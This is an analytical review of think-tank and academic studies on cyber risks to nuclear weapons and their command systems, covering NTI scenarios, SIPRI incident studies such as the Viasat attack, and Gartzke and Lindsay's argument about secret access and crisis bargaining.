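In one scenario, an attacker who has passed a supplier's background checks adds malicious code to digital components during the assembly of a weapon or delivery system. The code can stay inactive until a crisis, and it may disable the weapon. Even if the code fails, the owner loses confidence in the weapon after discovering it or believing a rival's claim to have planted it.

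Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think finding such code is more likely to cause trouble than its use, and perhaps more dangerous. Officials who found it during a crisis would not know how many other components it had reached or what its author meant to do. The uncertainty would be worse if the code turned up in a satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. In the most extreme case, which they rate as the least likely, the United States might feel pressure to use its weapons before they failed, or an enemy might feel bold enough to strike.

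The study group cites a 2016 workshop of the Air Force Studies Board, where industry speakers confirmed that someone could compromise the defence supply chain. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, warned that the growing use of foreign suppliers might put weapons at risk. The Obama administration had reportedly planned to place cyber weapons in Russian infrastructure, and in 2018 American officials said Russian hackers had gained a foothold in American and European infrastructure.

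None of this involves a nuclear weapon. The study group concedes that secure factories make many of the key parts, and it worries more about the warning and communications equipment around the weapons. Still, this is the best supported of the four scenarios, and the group's answer to "Could it happen?" is too cautious. States do seem to want hidden access to one another's systems for later use, and the code would damage confidence even if it didn't work.

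### Cyber-assisted theft of a weapon

In one scenario, the security systems at a base fail during political unrest in a European country that stores American nuclear weapons, and commanders temporarily lose control of the storage buildings. Weeks later they discover that at least one weapon is missing.

This scenario is modeled on Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey. During the coup attempt of July 2016, the base lost power, American aircraft could not fly, and the authorities detained the Turkish base commander. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that the nuclear weapons there were at serious risk. Woolf (2016), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, a note for Congress, cites unofficial reports of about 50 bombs at the base and says the Turkish government cut the power for nearly a week.

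The weapons had several layers of protection that didn't depend on Turkish goodwill. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center, drawing on Woolf's work, describes underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, American guards, and a perimeter reportedly upgraded in 2015. Each bomb is about 12 feet long and hard to move without the right equipment, and coded locks are meant to prevent anyone from arming it without authority. Fighter Sweep quoted a spokesman for the American command in Europe as saying there had been no chaos and no attempt to challenge American control. He had good reason to sound calm, but no evidence has emerged that anyone tried to reach the vaults.

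Other specialists were less reassured. The Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016) reported that Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists wanted the bombs withdrawn. He estimated that about 130 people were fully assigned to guard them at the American nuclear base closest to a war zone.

Incirlik supports his worry about where the weapons were, but not the cyber part of the scenario, because the government itself cut the electricity. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say there are established cases of cyber tools defeating access controls, but give no example. A thief would need to get past the guards, open a vault, remove a heavy bomb and then defeat its lock. A cyberattack might help with the alarms and doors, but would do little to help a thief get past the guards or move the bomb. A base also seems unlikely to take weeks to notice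 the loss.

The NTI report gives a forged launch order a lower rating, without explaining why. In this, the NTI's worries differ from the popular picture of a hacker who fires a missile. Most of the danger in its scenarios comes from what leaders believe.

### From doubtful computers to nuclear policy

The NTI's central argument begins with the digital parts in nuclear weapons systems. The systems' owners can't prove that nobody has tampered with these parts, and they don't control everything the systems depend on, such as the electricity grid. A 2013 study by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board had reached a similar view of American military computers. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer conclude that technical defences are essential but can't give enough confidence by themselves. They say governments should assume that an intruder may already be inside, and change their nuclear policy and posture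 to make an intrusion less dangerous.

A hypothetical example shows why this might follow. Suppose the yearly chance of a convincing false warning is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and nobody can narrow it down. Suppose leaders with only minutes to think would act on such a warning one time in ten. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Better computer security would lower that risk, but by an amount nobody could measure. If leaders had longer to check and so acted only one time in 100, the risk would fall tenfold, whatever the true chance of a false warning.

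This argument is strong for mistaken launches but applies poorly to the other dangers. For example, more time to decide would do little to help a president who fears that the missiles contain malicious code. Changes in posture also have drawbacks if they leave weapons more exposed to a real attack or harder to use.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also never say how much confidence would be enough. No nuclear command system has ever been certain to work, as the accidents of 1979 and 1980 showed well before hacking was a widespread concern. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called the American system "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer answer that such a statement can at best be true at one moment. Their answer is reasonable, but it applies to any assurance about any computer. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare the remaining cyber risk with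 the risk of each policy change, and the scenarios contain no estimate of either.

The NTI's press release was headlined *New Report Finds Nuclear Weapons and Related Systems Increasingly Vulnerable to Cyberattack*. The study group had good reasons to think the systems were vulnerable, but it had not measured whether they were becoming more so. In their foreword, the co-chairs went further and asked whether nuclear deterrence itself was becoming obsolete. The report repeats the question in its conclusion but does not answer it, and its recommendations assume that the United States will keep a nuclear deterrent.

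### Other countries and the talks with Russia

The study group looked at American systems, and NTI promised a later phase on other countries' vulnerabilities. NTI does not appear to have published results from that phase. Its project web page, *Developing Options to Address Cyber Threats to Nuclear Weapons*, lists the 2018 report and its launch event but no study of any other country.

The NTI had the report translated and presented it in Moscow. Pedanov opens *Nuclear Weapons Vulnerable To Cyber Threats*, an opinion piece about the presentation, by reporting that technical means alone can't protect American nuclear weapons. This accurately summarizes a study of American systems, but it also shows how publishing only about one's own country can be awkward.

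Talks between American and Russian specialists began in Moscow in 2019 and continued online in 2020 and 2021. According to NTI's *U.S.-Russia Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Dialogue*, its partner was the Institute for US and Canadian Studies in Moscow. NTI published the results in English and Russian as *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), about 19 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. None of the participants represented a government, and, as in 2018, they did not have to agree with everything in the text.

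Nine people took part on the American and British side and ten on the Russian side. The Russians included the retired generals Viktor Esin, who had been chief of staff of the forces that operate Russia's land-based missiles, and Pavel Zolotarev, who had written about the cybersecurity of nuclear control systems. Six of the nine Western participants had belonged to the 2018 study group, so their agreement with its findings adds little evidence for them. The Russians' views are more informative because they had no part in the earlier study and some had inside knowledge of Russia's nuclear arsenal.

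The two sides agreed that the cyber threat to nuclear weapons was a serious risk to strategic stability and would probably grow. They were less worried about a surprise attack than about miscalculation, accident or escalation. Many of the dangers they listed repeat the 2018 scenarios: false signals in the early-warning system, lost communications, compromised suppliers and failed security at bases. They also considered the corruption of machine-learning tools that might help leaders make decisions. They were more definite about lost communications, saying that the existing links between the two countries' risk-reduction centres would not survive to connect leaders in a nuclear crisis.

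The list is almost the same for both countries, which limits its value as evidence. It includes American incidents but no Russian ones, and gives little detail on how Russian systems differ. Retired officers probably could not offer more than this general agreement in public, but it doesn't make up for the lack of research on other countries.

The most useful addition is the risk that a country will mistake spying on its nuclear command system for preparation to disable its weapons. Much of the evidence would look the same in either case. The victim might also blame its main rival for an intrusion by a third country. A promise not to spy on these systems would help only if each side believed it, and the participants accepted that reliable verification might be impossible.

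## SIPRI's studies of cyber incidents and escalation across domains

Chatham House and the NTI both started with the parts of a nuclear weapons system and asked where an attacker might get in, whereas SIPRI's researchers mostly start with events. They collect past cyber incidents, compare the doctrines that governments publish, and ask specialists from rival countries how each side would interpret the other's behaviour. They study escalation, the process by which a conflict grows more intense or draws in new weapons and new countries, and particularly how it crosses between domains, which are arenas of military operations such as land, sea, air, outer space or cyberspace. Their studies contain little about how well a particular launch system would resist an intruder, but they include views from countries that the two 2018 reports left out.

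### Experts from rival countries

In 2019 and 2020 SIPRI published a series on artificial intelligence and nuclear risk, made up of three volumes of essays by experts from different regions, followed by a final report that brought the subject together. The volumes gave Euro-Atlantic, East Asian and South Asian perspectives. The Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for the two-year project. Vincent Boulanin, the final report's lead author, concedes in SIPRI's announcement of it, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, that any account of when and how nuclear-armed states will adopt the technology is speculative, because those states have not been open about it. Essays like these are good evidence of what specialists in a region worry about, but much weaker evidence of what its armed forces have installed.

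A later project, funded by the German Federal Foreign Office, compared how China, Russia and the United States approach cyber operations. Its stated aim was to advise the European Union, so its papers end with recommendations for the EU. Saalman, the project's senior researcher, began with a report on the doctrines of the three countries and the EU. One of its findings was that the EU and the United States increasingly share Chinese and Russian worries about how information warfare affects domestic stability.

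In June 2023 SIPRI brought together more than 30 technical, legal, diplomatic, academic and military experts from China, Russia, Europe and the United States, in Stockholm and online. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule probably made the Chinese and Russian participants more willing to talk, but readers can't judge how much an unnamed expert was likely to know.

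SIPRI defines an incident broadly. In an earlier SIPRI report, Johan Turell, Boulanin and their co-authors argued that governments focus too much on deterring attacks, which does little to prevent failures caused by faulty systems or human error. This warning is sensible for nuclear command because the best-documented false alarms were accidents.

### Nine incidents

In September, SIPRI (2023) published *Cyber Crossover and Its Escalatory Risks for Europe* by Lora Saalman, Fei Su and Larisa Saveleva Dovgal, who come from the United States, China and Russia. The paper examines nine incidents that allegedly involved Chinese, Russian or American actors and in which methods associated with crime served the aims of war. It sorts them by type of operation instead of by attacker or target, because attackers are hard to identify and the damage often spreads across several industries. For each case,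 it records how companies, governments and, where relevant, international bodies responded.

Ransomware locks a victim's data, or threatens to publish it, to extort payment. A wiper destroys data. A remote access trojan lets an outsider control a computer. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic until it stops working.

| Type of operation | Incident | What happened |
|---|---|---|
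| Ransomware | University Hospital Düsseldorf, 2020 | An attack on 30 servers forced the hospital to cancel hundreds of operations |
| Ransomware | Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | A major fuel pipeline closed for about six days, and its owner paid about $4.4 million |
| Ransomware | Roscosmos, Russia's space agency, 2022 | Hackers took documents and claimed to have cut Russia's control of its spy satellites |
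| Ransomware and trojans | Bronze Starlight, from 2021 | A group with alleged Chinese links used ransomware to hide the theft of company data |
| Ransomware and trojans | Northwestern Polytechnical University, China, 2022 | China accused the US National Security Agency of stealing technical data |
| Ransomware and wipers | WhisperGate, January 2022 | Fake ransom demands hid an attempt to disable Ukrainian government computers |
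| Ransomware and wipers | FoxBlade, February 2022 | A wiper hit more than 12 Ukrainian organisations and also appeared in Latvia and Lithuania |
| Denial of service, ransomware and wipers | Viasat, February 2022 | An attack on a satellite broadband network cut off users across Europe |
| Denial of service, ransomware and wipers | KillNet, 2022–2023 | A pro-Russian group attacked websites in countries that supported Ukraine |

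Not all the cases fit the criteria well. The Düsseldorf attack was ordinary blackmail, apparently aimed at the neighbouring university. Early reports blamed Russia, but the culprits turned out to be Ukrainian. A patient died, though investigators found that she was so ill that the attack was not necessarily the cause. Saalman and her co-authors report this, but later in the paper they treat the case as the first death from a cyberattack.

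Saalman and colleagues identify four factors in the nine cases that could lead to escalation, one of which is the use of decoys. WhisperGate displayed a ransom demand but had no means of restoring the data, so a victim who believed the demand would have mistaken a military operation for a crime. The Düsseldorf case illustrates the opposite mistake, suspecting a hostile country when the attackers are criminals.

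A second factor is the growing role of volunteers and companies. In February 2022 Ukraine's digital minister called for a volunteer "IT Army", whose targets came to include Russian banks, government websites, railways and the power grid. Microsoft helped defend Ukrainian networks. A government under attack may find it hard to tell whether volunteers or companies are acting for a state, and may decide that the distinction doesn't matter.

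The other two factors are damage to bystanders and physical consequences, which may come from the attack itself or from the victim's response. In September 2022 a Russian diplomat, speaking about satellites, told a United Nations meeting that "quasi-civilian" infrastructure could become a legitimate target for retaliation.

The SIPRI study also cites Thales, a French defence company, which reported that the share of the world's cyberattacks aimed at EU countries rose from 9.8 to 46.5 per cent during 2022. Most of these were denial-of-service attacks, which usually take a website down temporarily. The figure is reasonable evidence that the war made Europe a more popular target, but it is almost no help in judging the risk of a wider war.

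None of the nine incidents is known to have provoked a military response by itself, but nine cases are too few to show that the risk is low. If each had carried a one in ten chance of provoking a response, all nine would still have passed without one about 39 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of nine). The cases were also chosen to illustrate a trend, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of escalation.

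The Chinese and Russian experts at the workshop complained that foreigners pay little attention to attacks on their countries. The complaint was fair, and the cases of the Chinese university and the Russian space agency partly address it. Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, published a technical report on the attack on the university, naming 41 tools that it attributed to the National Security Agency. According to one Chinese participant, this was the first time Beijing had backed a public accusation with forensic detail from a private company. The evidence comes from the accusing side, as it does for most Western accusations against China and Russia.

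### The attack on Viasat's network

The Viasat attack is the most relevant of the nine cases to nuclear command, because it was a military operation against satellite communications. It began about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It targeted KA-SAT, a broadband network that a subsidiary of the French operator Eutelsat ran for Viasat, an American company. The Ukrainian army and police both used the network, and the attackers were probably trying to cut off the army's communications.

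Viasat first detected a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine. The attack also overwrote data in customers' modems, which could then no longer connect. The company said at first that the modems were not permanently damaged. Sentinel Labs, a security research group, later concluded that the attackers had misused the network's management system to send out wiper malware. The attack disabled customers' equipment on the ground, and the satellite itself did not fail.

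The damage spread because the army shared the network with civilians in many countries. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connection. The attack disrupted emergency services in France and interrupted the remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Nobody has shown that the attackers intended any of this, and they may not have known who else was on the network.

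In May 2022 the EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack, but Russia has not accepted responsibility. The EU condemned the attack and said it was considering further steps. It did not treat the disruption in France and Germany as an armed attack on its members, although a Russian military operation had affected a NATO country's emergency services. In this case, at least, governments could distinguish collateral damage from an attack on themselves, and they responded mildly.

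EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, describes the attack's significance for military operations as limited, based on public reports. It also counts 30,000 replacement modems and gives the attack the highest intensity score in the database, 4 out of a possible 15. SIPRI's researchers say more about the spillover than about whether the attack worked. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that an operation of modest military value can still cause trouble in several countries that are not at war.

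The Viasat attack provides very little evidence about whether anyone could penetrate NC3. KA-SAT was a commercial service, the attack hit its consumer segment, and nothing suggests that any nuclear orders ran through the affected modems. The case is relevant by analogy, because China, Russia and the United States all use space systems for missile warning and for nuclear command and communications, as SIPRI (2024) points out in a paper on space and nuclear weapons. An attacker who disabled a network to cut off an army's communications could accidentally cut a nuclear link too, if the network also carried nuclear traffic. The Viasat attack makes such an accident more plausible, but its likelihood depends on how well governments separate and protect their nuclear links, which no public incident can establish.

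Any collection of incidents also leaves out those that stayed secret. The Viasat attack became public because people's internet stopped working. Someone who got into a nuclear command network would probably try to stay hidden, and a government that caught the intruder would have strong reasons to keep quiet. SIPRI's list is therefore weak evidence of how common such intrusions are, or whether any have happened.

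### Satellites and false alarms

*Mapping Cyber-related Missile and Satellite Incidents and Confidence-building Measures*, a second paper by the same three authors, followed in November 2023 and covers systems much closer to nuclear forces. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) draws on it to warn that such incidents could "elicit conventional or even nuclear retaliation" if both sides have nuclear weapons. His reason is that nuclear deterrence depends so heavily on space systems.

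Two incidents described in the September paper give some idea of how this might begin. In March 2022 a group called Network Battalion 65 announced that President Putin had lost control of his spy satellites. It had apparently stolen documents from Roscosmos, but Saalman and her co-authors found no evidence that it had taken over any satellite. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the agency, called the hackers swindlers and said the control centres were working normally. He also said disabling any country's satellites would be a cause for war.

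So a false claim by amateurs drew a threat of war from a senior official within days, but nothing followed. Rogozin could check with his own control centres, and once he had denied the claim he had no reason to act on it. A government that could not check so easily, or whose satellites had an ordinary fault that day, would face a harder decision.

In the other incident, in February 2023, hackers got into Russian media outlets and broadcast false warnings of a missile strike. Saalman and colleagues mention it together with the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but the comparison is loose. In those cases military equipment misled the officers watching for an attack, whereas the 2023 warnings went out to the public, and there is no sign that the early-warning system reported anything. Wan writes that cyber operations during the war have "triggered false missile alarms", which a reader could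 easily take to mean military alarms.

### Where the threshold lies

Wilfred Wan, who runs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction and previously worked on the same subject at UNIDIR, published a paper in January 2026 that focuses more on how governments might interpret cyber incidents than on the incidents themselves. He starts from the problem that states have not agreed when a cyber operation amounts to a "use of force" or an "armed attack", the terms used in international law to decide when a state may defend itself. A missile that destroys a radar station is plainly an armed attack, but it is much less clear how to classify software that switches the radar off for an hour without damaging it.

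Governments have a long record of what rivals have and have not tolerated with conventional weapons, but only a short one for cyberspace and outer space. Wan gives the example of an unannounced manoeuvre near a satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. The state that moves its spacecraft may consider this routine, while the satellite's owner may see preparation for an attack. Ministries within one government may disagree about the manoeuvre, as may allies, which makes the response harder for the other side to interpret.

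Governments have begun to fill the gap. In its Yearbook summary, published in June, SIPRI (2026) counts 35 states, along with the African Union and the EU, that have set out how they think international law applies in cyberspace. The 35 states are fewer than one in five UN members. The UN also agreed in 2025 to set up a permanent forum on state behaviour in cyberspace, although its members still disagree about the law.

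Nuclear doctrine has become broader. In 2024 Russia extended its conditions for nuclear use to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear one, and North Korea had made a similar change in 2022. The United States says that its nuclear forces deter "all forms of strategic attack". Wan argues that as more kinds of acts come to be seen as possible strategic attacks, more of them could lead to unplanned nuclear use.

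Wan doesn't really address one objection to drawing clearer lines. A government that announced exactly which cyber operations it would treat as an armed attack would also show its rivals which ones they could get away with. Staying vague may deter some of those operations. His case is strongest for the few systems, such as early-warning satellites, where a misunderstanding would be catastrophic, because there a state gains more from being understood than from keeping a rival guessing.

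Wan also worries that small incidents may add up. A state might carry out ten intrusions in a year, each about a tenth as serious as what its rival would treat as an attack. The attacker judges each one separately and believes it has stayed well below the threshold. If the victim adds up the year's intrusions, the tenth reaches that threshold. Neither side has been careless by its own count, but the attacker gets no warning that its next small operation will bring a large response.

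This is plausible, but his examples don't show it happening. He cites Stuxnet and the repeated disruption of Ukraine's power supply. Both involved physical effects or important services, which he thinks make a change of judgement more likely. But Stuxnet was essentially one campaign, and Iran did not respond with military force. Much of the disruption in Ukraine has come during a war already under way. Repetition could also have the opposite effect, because a government that deals with intrusions every week may come to regard them as normal. The mild response to the Viasat attack is at least as consistent with that explanation.

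### Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers

The paper's most striking example is a drone attack that involved no hacking. On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with more than 100 drones that it had smuggled into the country over several months. The targeted aircraft had been launching cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, but some can also carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but by destroying these aircraft it reduced the nuclear forces of Russia, which has the world's largest stockpile.

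Accounts of the damage differ, even within SIPRI, and the figures are not settled. The Yearbook summary says that the attack reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Wan says that it disabled between 10 and 13 nuclear-capable bombers, a figure he takes from an article on the Russian news site Pravda.ru. If 10 to 13 aircraft were a third of the fleet, Russia would have had only 30 to 39 such bombers, and outside estimates are usually well above that. The two figures may measure different things, since a damaged aircraft is not necessarily out of service.

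Wan's statement that the attack "effectively undermined" Russian nuclear forces is too strong. Russia keeps most of its long-range nuclear weapons on land-based missiles and submarines, and by SIPRI's own figures, the warheads on high alert are carried by ballistic missiles, not bombers. The attack shrank the bomber force and drove it to other bases, but Russia could still have retaliated against anyone.

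Ukraine's attack on the bombers is a much better example of entanglement than Viasat, though, because this time the equipment had both conventional and nuclear roles. Ukraine had an obvious conventional reason to hit the bombers, but Russia had to decide whether that was the only reason and whether Western governments had helped. Ukraine reportedly did not tell the United States beforehand, and Wan treats this as a warning that a third country can upset relations between two nuclear-armed states without consulting either. If Russia had concluded that a nuclear-armed government was behind the attack, its 2024 doctrine might have allowed a nuclear response.

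Some Russian commentators raised the possibility of a nuclear response, and some military bloggers demanded one, but officials did neither. In *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption* (2026), SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, nevertheless treats the attack as a sign that drones create new routes from conventional to nuclear war. He cites Wan on this point, so the two are not separate findings. Both are right that the route exists. But this was a severe test, with visible losses and a plausible suspicion of foreign help, and Russia's leaders still kept their response below the nuclear level. They may not always do so, particularly if a future attack hits early-warning radars or command posts instead of aircraft.

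The drones got through because people smuggled them close to the bases, so the attack doesn't show how vulnerable Russian bombers are to cyberattack. An attempt to disable the same aircraft through their software would face quite different obstacles, and would leave Russia much less certain about what had happened and who was responsible.

Wan's example reflects his view that researchers focus too much on NC3 itself and too little on the wider setting in which leaders make nuclear decisions. The Global Challenges Foundation, which supported his research, makes a similar argument in a report on weapons of mass destruction, calling the mixing of conventional and nuclear missions arguably more worrying than the use of AI in nuclear command.

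### Cyber operations and nuclear forces in the 2026 Yearbook

SIPRI's annual Yearbook covers cyber operations and nuclear forces in separate chapters. SIPRI's summary of the cyber chapter describes cyber operations as a normal part of war in 2025. Russia and Ukraine carried them out continuously, Iran and Israel used them against each other, and India and Pakistan openly made them part of an armed conflict for the first time. Outside the war zones, spying campaigns suggested that some states may be gaining access to rivals' networks for use in a later conflict. The summary does not mention anyone gaining access to a nuclear command system.

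In the nuclear chapter, *World nuclear forces*, Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and 4,012 were with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles. A false warning would be most dangerous with these warheads, because crews could launch them soonest. Nearly all belong to Russia and the United States, though China and India may now sometimes keep a few warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime. The Yearbook summary lists the two most destabilising developments in nuclear forces as entanglement and the spread of missiles that carry several warheads for separate targets.

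In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a press release for the Yearbook, Korda says that some nuclear-armed states are becoming more authoritarian and that nobody can now assume their leaders will receive accurate data in a crisis. Frightened subordinates could mislead a leader as effectively as spoofed data could, and better computer security would not prevent this.

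Outsiders are also likely to know less about all these forces in future. Britain no longer publishes the size of its arsenal, and in March 2026 France said it would stop too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, along with its inspections and data exchanges. Haggag expects public knowledge of how states deploy and operate their nuclear weapons to shrink over time, which would leave researchers who rely on open sources with less information.

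## Academic arguments about secret access and shared systems

Think tanks have mostly studied systems and incidents, but a few academics have tried to work out how leaders would behave in a crisis if someone had got into a nuclear command system, or if they feared that someone had. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, the political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue that the worst intrusion is one the victim never notices. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020), a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, worries more about intrusions that the victim notices and misreads.

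All three rely mainly on theories of deterrence and bargaining, because no public record describes a nuclear crisis in which one side had hacked the other's command system.

### Displayed missiles and hidden code

Gartzke and Lindsay doubt most warnings about cyberwar. They think hacking usually makes strong states a little stronger and lets weak ones be a nuisance. They make an exception for nuclear command because of how deterrence works.

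A threat only deters a rival that knows about it. Most weapons become less useful when an enemy learns about them, because the enemy can plan around them. Nuclear missiles lose very little, since defences are poor and a single missile that gets through could destroy a capital. Governments can therefore reveal them at little risk. Even the secretive Soviet Union drove missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let satellites photograph its missile and submarine bases.

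The article combines this with a common theory of why wars happen. War harms both sides, so two governments that agree on how a war would go can usually find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. They are less likely to find one when they disagree about their relative strength, and displaying arsenals reduces that disagreement.

A cyber intrusion depends on the victim not knowing about it. According to the article, Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and within weeks of its discovery engineers had patched the flaws it used. A government can't easily use such access as a threat, because a vague threat sounds like a bluff and the victim could use the details of a specific one to make repairs. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and compare it to Pearl Harbor, where Japan could not warn the United States about the planned attack because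 the Americans would have moved their ships.

Secretly disabling part of a rival's nuclear command system is dangerous because the two sides then judge the rival's strength differently. The attacker knows that the rival's threats are weaker than they look, but can't say so without losing the advantage. The rival, unaware of the damage, keeps making threats it can no longer fully carry out, so both sides have a reason to stand firm. Allies can make the same mistake, because a country that relies on the rival's protection may take risks it would avoid if it knew the protection had failed.

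### A crisis between A and B

An example with invented figures shows how this could lead to war. Two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a dispute. A gains 30 if it presses its claim and B yields, but loses 100 if B retaliates with nuclear weapons. Both governments think there is an even chance that B would carry out its threat to retaliate. A's expected loss from pressing its claim is therefore 35 (half of 100 minus half of 30), so it backs down. B has made the same calculation and expects A to back down.

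Now A gets into B's command system and believes it can block 80 per cent of B's retaliation. The chance of a nuclear strike on A falls from 50 to 10 per cent, and A's expected loss falls from 50 to 10. A still expects to gain 15 from the cases in which B yields, so pressing on brings an expected net gain of 5, even if A gains nothing when it blocks a strike. A therefore presses on. B does not know about the intrusion and still expects A to back down, so it stands firm.

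A would have given way without the intrusion, and nobody would have fired. The intrusion creates an even chance that B tries to launch and a 10 per cent chance that B succeeds. It makes a nuclear war less damaging to A but much more likely. Lindsay's 2019 essay describes the same trade-off.

A's access may also have stopped working without A noticing, perhaps because B replaced some equipment. A still expects an average gain of 5 and presses on, but it faces a 50 per cent chance of a nuclear strike and an average loss of 35. Both governments are overconfident. With these figures, A needs to block more than 70 per cent of retaliation to expect a gain, so it should press on only if it is at least 88 per cent sure that its access still works. A careful government would rarely be that sure, since it can't test the access without risking discovery.

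If A instead reveals what it has done, the two governments agree about the odds again. If B can repair the damage at once, A's expected loss returns to 35 and A backs down, though B now knows that A was preparing to disable its weapons. If B can't repair it in time, both governments know that A stands to gain by pressing on, and B has a reason to compromise. But B might also fire while it still can, or accept a deal and break it after the repair.

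Gartzke and Lindsay classify the outcomes by whether anyone has actually gained access and by what the target has noticed. A target can "detect" an intrusion that never happened, either by mistake or because a rival wants it to worry.

| What the target notices | Nobody has got in | Someone has got in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War |
| An intrusion it can't repair | The rival can bluff, or the target may fire first | The rival can coerce, or the target may fire first |
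| An intrusion it repairs | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

The label "War" in the top row is too strong. According to the text, only the risk of war rises, and the size of that rise depends on how much harm a nuclear strike would do. In the example, A accepts a 10 per cent chance of nuclear attack because the loss is only about three times the gain. If A's loss from a strike were 1,000 instead of 100, the same access would leave an expected loss of 100 against an expected gain of 15, and A would back down as before. A would have to block more than 97 per cent of retaliation to expect a net gain. By the article's own account, each side has little to gain and much to lose from a nuclear war if even a few missiles might get through. The argument is therefore convincing only where access looks almost complete, or where the rival has so few weapons that other forces could deal with the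 rest.

B is also unlikely to be completely unaware of the danger. After Stuxnet, any nuclear-armed government must suspect that someone has tried to get into its systems, and this suspicion may lead it to threaten less. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that such doubts could make states more careful. They expect governments to underestimate the problem anyway, but give no evidence for this.

### Which pairs of states are most at risk

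According to the published abstract of *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, stability between two nuclear-armed states depends partly on how well each can attack and defend computer networks. The most dangerous pairs are very unequal, because the stronger state can probably break into the weaker one's networks, while the weaker state may not notice and may still be willing to go to the brink of war. The abstract's examples are the United States and North Korea, and Israel and Iran, though Iran has no nuclear weapons.

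The United States and China come next. Gartzke and Lindsay think the stronger side would almost certainly prepare such an operation in case deterrence failed, and the weaker side would have a reasonable chance of detecting it. Coercion and growing hostility are the more likely results. India and Pakistan are more evenly matched. Their weak defences might tempt an attacker, but perhaps neither has enough skill to exploit them. Deterrence is most likely to hold between the United States and Russia, because both defend their networks well. An American advantage in hacking therefore makes some crises involving the United States more dangerous.

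This ranking is based on reasoning about types of state rather than on actual crises because, according to the article, secrecy leaves too little data to study them. Parts of it are also out of date. In 2016 North Korea had about a dozen bombs and no meaningful way of delivering them, but it tested intercontinental missiles the following year. A larger force that can reach American cities should make Washington less willing to rely on blocking only part of it.

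Lindsay kept the same order in 2019, with a moderate risk for the United States, Russia and China. To compare countries' cyber strength, he used his own judgement and an index from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The index scores countries on such things as laws, training and international cooperation, and only Singapore scored higher than the United States. A good score is weak evidence that a country could protect its nuclear command system, and even weaker evidence that it could break into another's.

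### How hard such an operation would be

The same essay gives good reasons to think few states could put themselves in A's position. Lindsay points out that a missile design can be tested on a range, whereas nearly every intrusion is custom-built for a single target. The attacker would have to learn how a particular command system works, predict how its operators would cope when parts of it failed, and then keep watching for signs of discovery without giving itself away. He thinks even the main American intelligence agencies would find this difficult. Any state that tried would also want other forces to fall back on if the operation failed, so he expects such attempts to come mainly from nuclear-armed states.

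Acton doubts that a cyberattack could permanently shut down a nuclear command system. Nuclear-armed states probably have several ways to send orders, and with enough time they could find others, including some that use no electronics. At best, an attacker could hope for a "pause button", which could still help if the attacker used the delay to destroy missiles on the ground. On this view, A's 80 per cent is generous, because the attack would only delay B's launch order, and A would have to destroy most of B's weapons before the order got through.

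During the Cold War, East German intelligence obtained documents about an American programme called Canopy Wing, which reportedly combined radio interference, simulated voices giving false commands, and precise strikes on command centres. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that nobody would have used it without attacking Soviet nuclear forces at the same time, because Soviet commanders would have recovered and expected the worst. Although the details remain sketchy, the programme is fairly good evidence that a state would consider attacking an enemy's nuclear command. It also suggests that such an attack has little value by itself.

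Successful access is rarer because it is difficult to achieve, but this doesn't make the people who have it more cautious. Officials who have spent years on an operation may trust it too much. Researchers have begun to test this with wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented crisis. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, one such study, criticizes the existing literature for not establishing which routes to nuclear use are more likely than others. According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, wargame research suggests that overconfidence in cyber access is especially dangerous when the access threatens a state's ability to retaliate. This fits the case in which A's access has failed without A noticing. But players know that nobody will die, so they may take more risks than a president would.

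Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could make nuclear use more likely. He rates four as plausible and most of the rest as merely possible or far-fetched. Fifteen depend on error, panic or confusion, and three on a malfunction or an act that neither government intended. Two more might tempt a rational leader under extra assumptions. He calls the cyber commitment problem the most dangerous because it is the only one that could lead to nuclear use even when leaders calculate correctly from what they know. In most of the others, a clear-thinking leader would see a reason to stop. He regards the discovery of sabotage in peacetime, such as the reported American interference with North Korean missiles, as very plausible but only indirectly dangerous, because it mainly adds to mistrust in later crises.

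Lindsay's list is useful because it separates routes that other writers blur together, though he acknowledges that some overlap. It can't show how large the total risk is, because twenty-one routes with a one-in-a-million chance each would add up to much less than a single route with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Lindsay calls all the routes on his list very unlikely.

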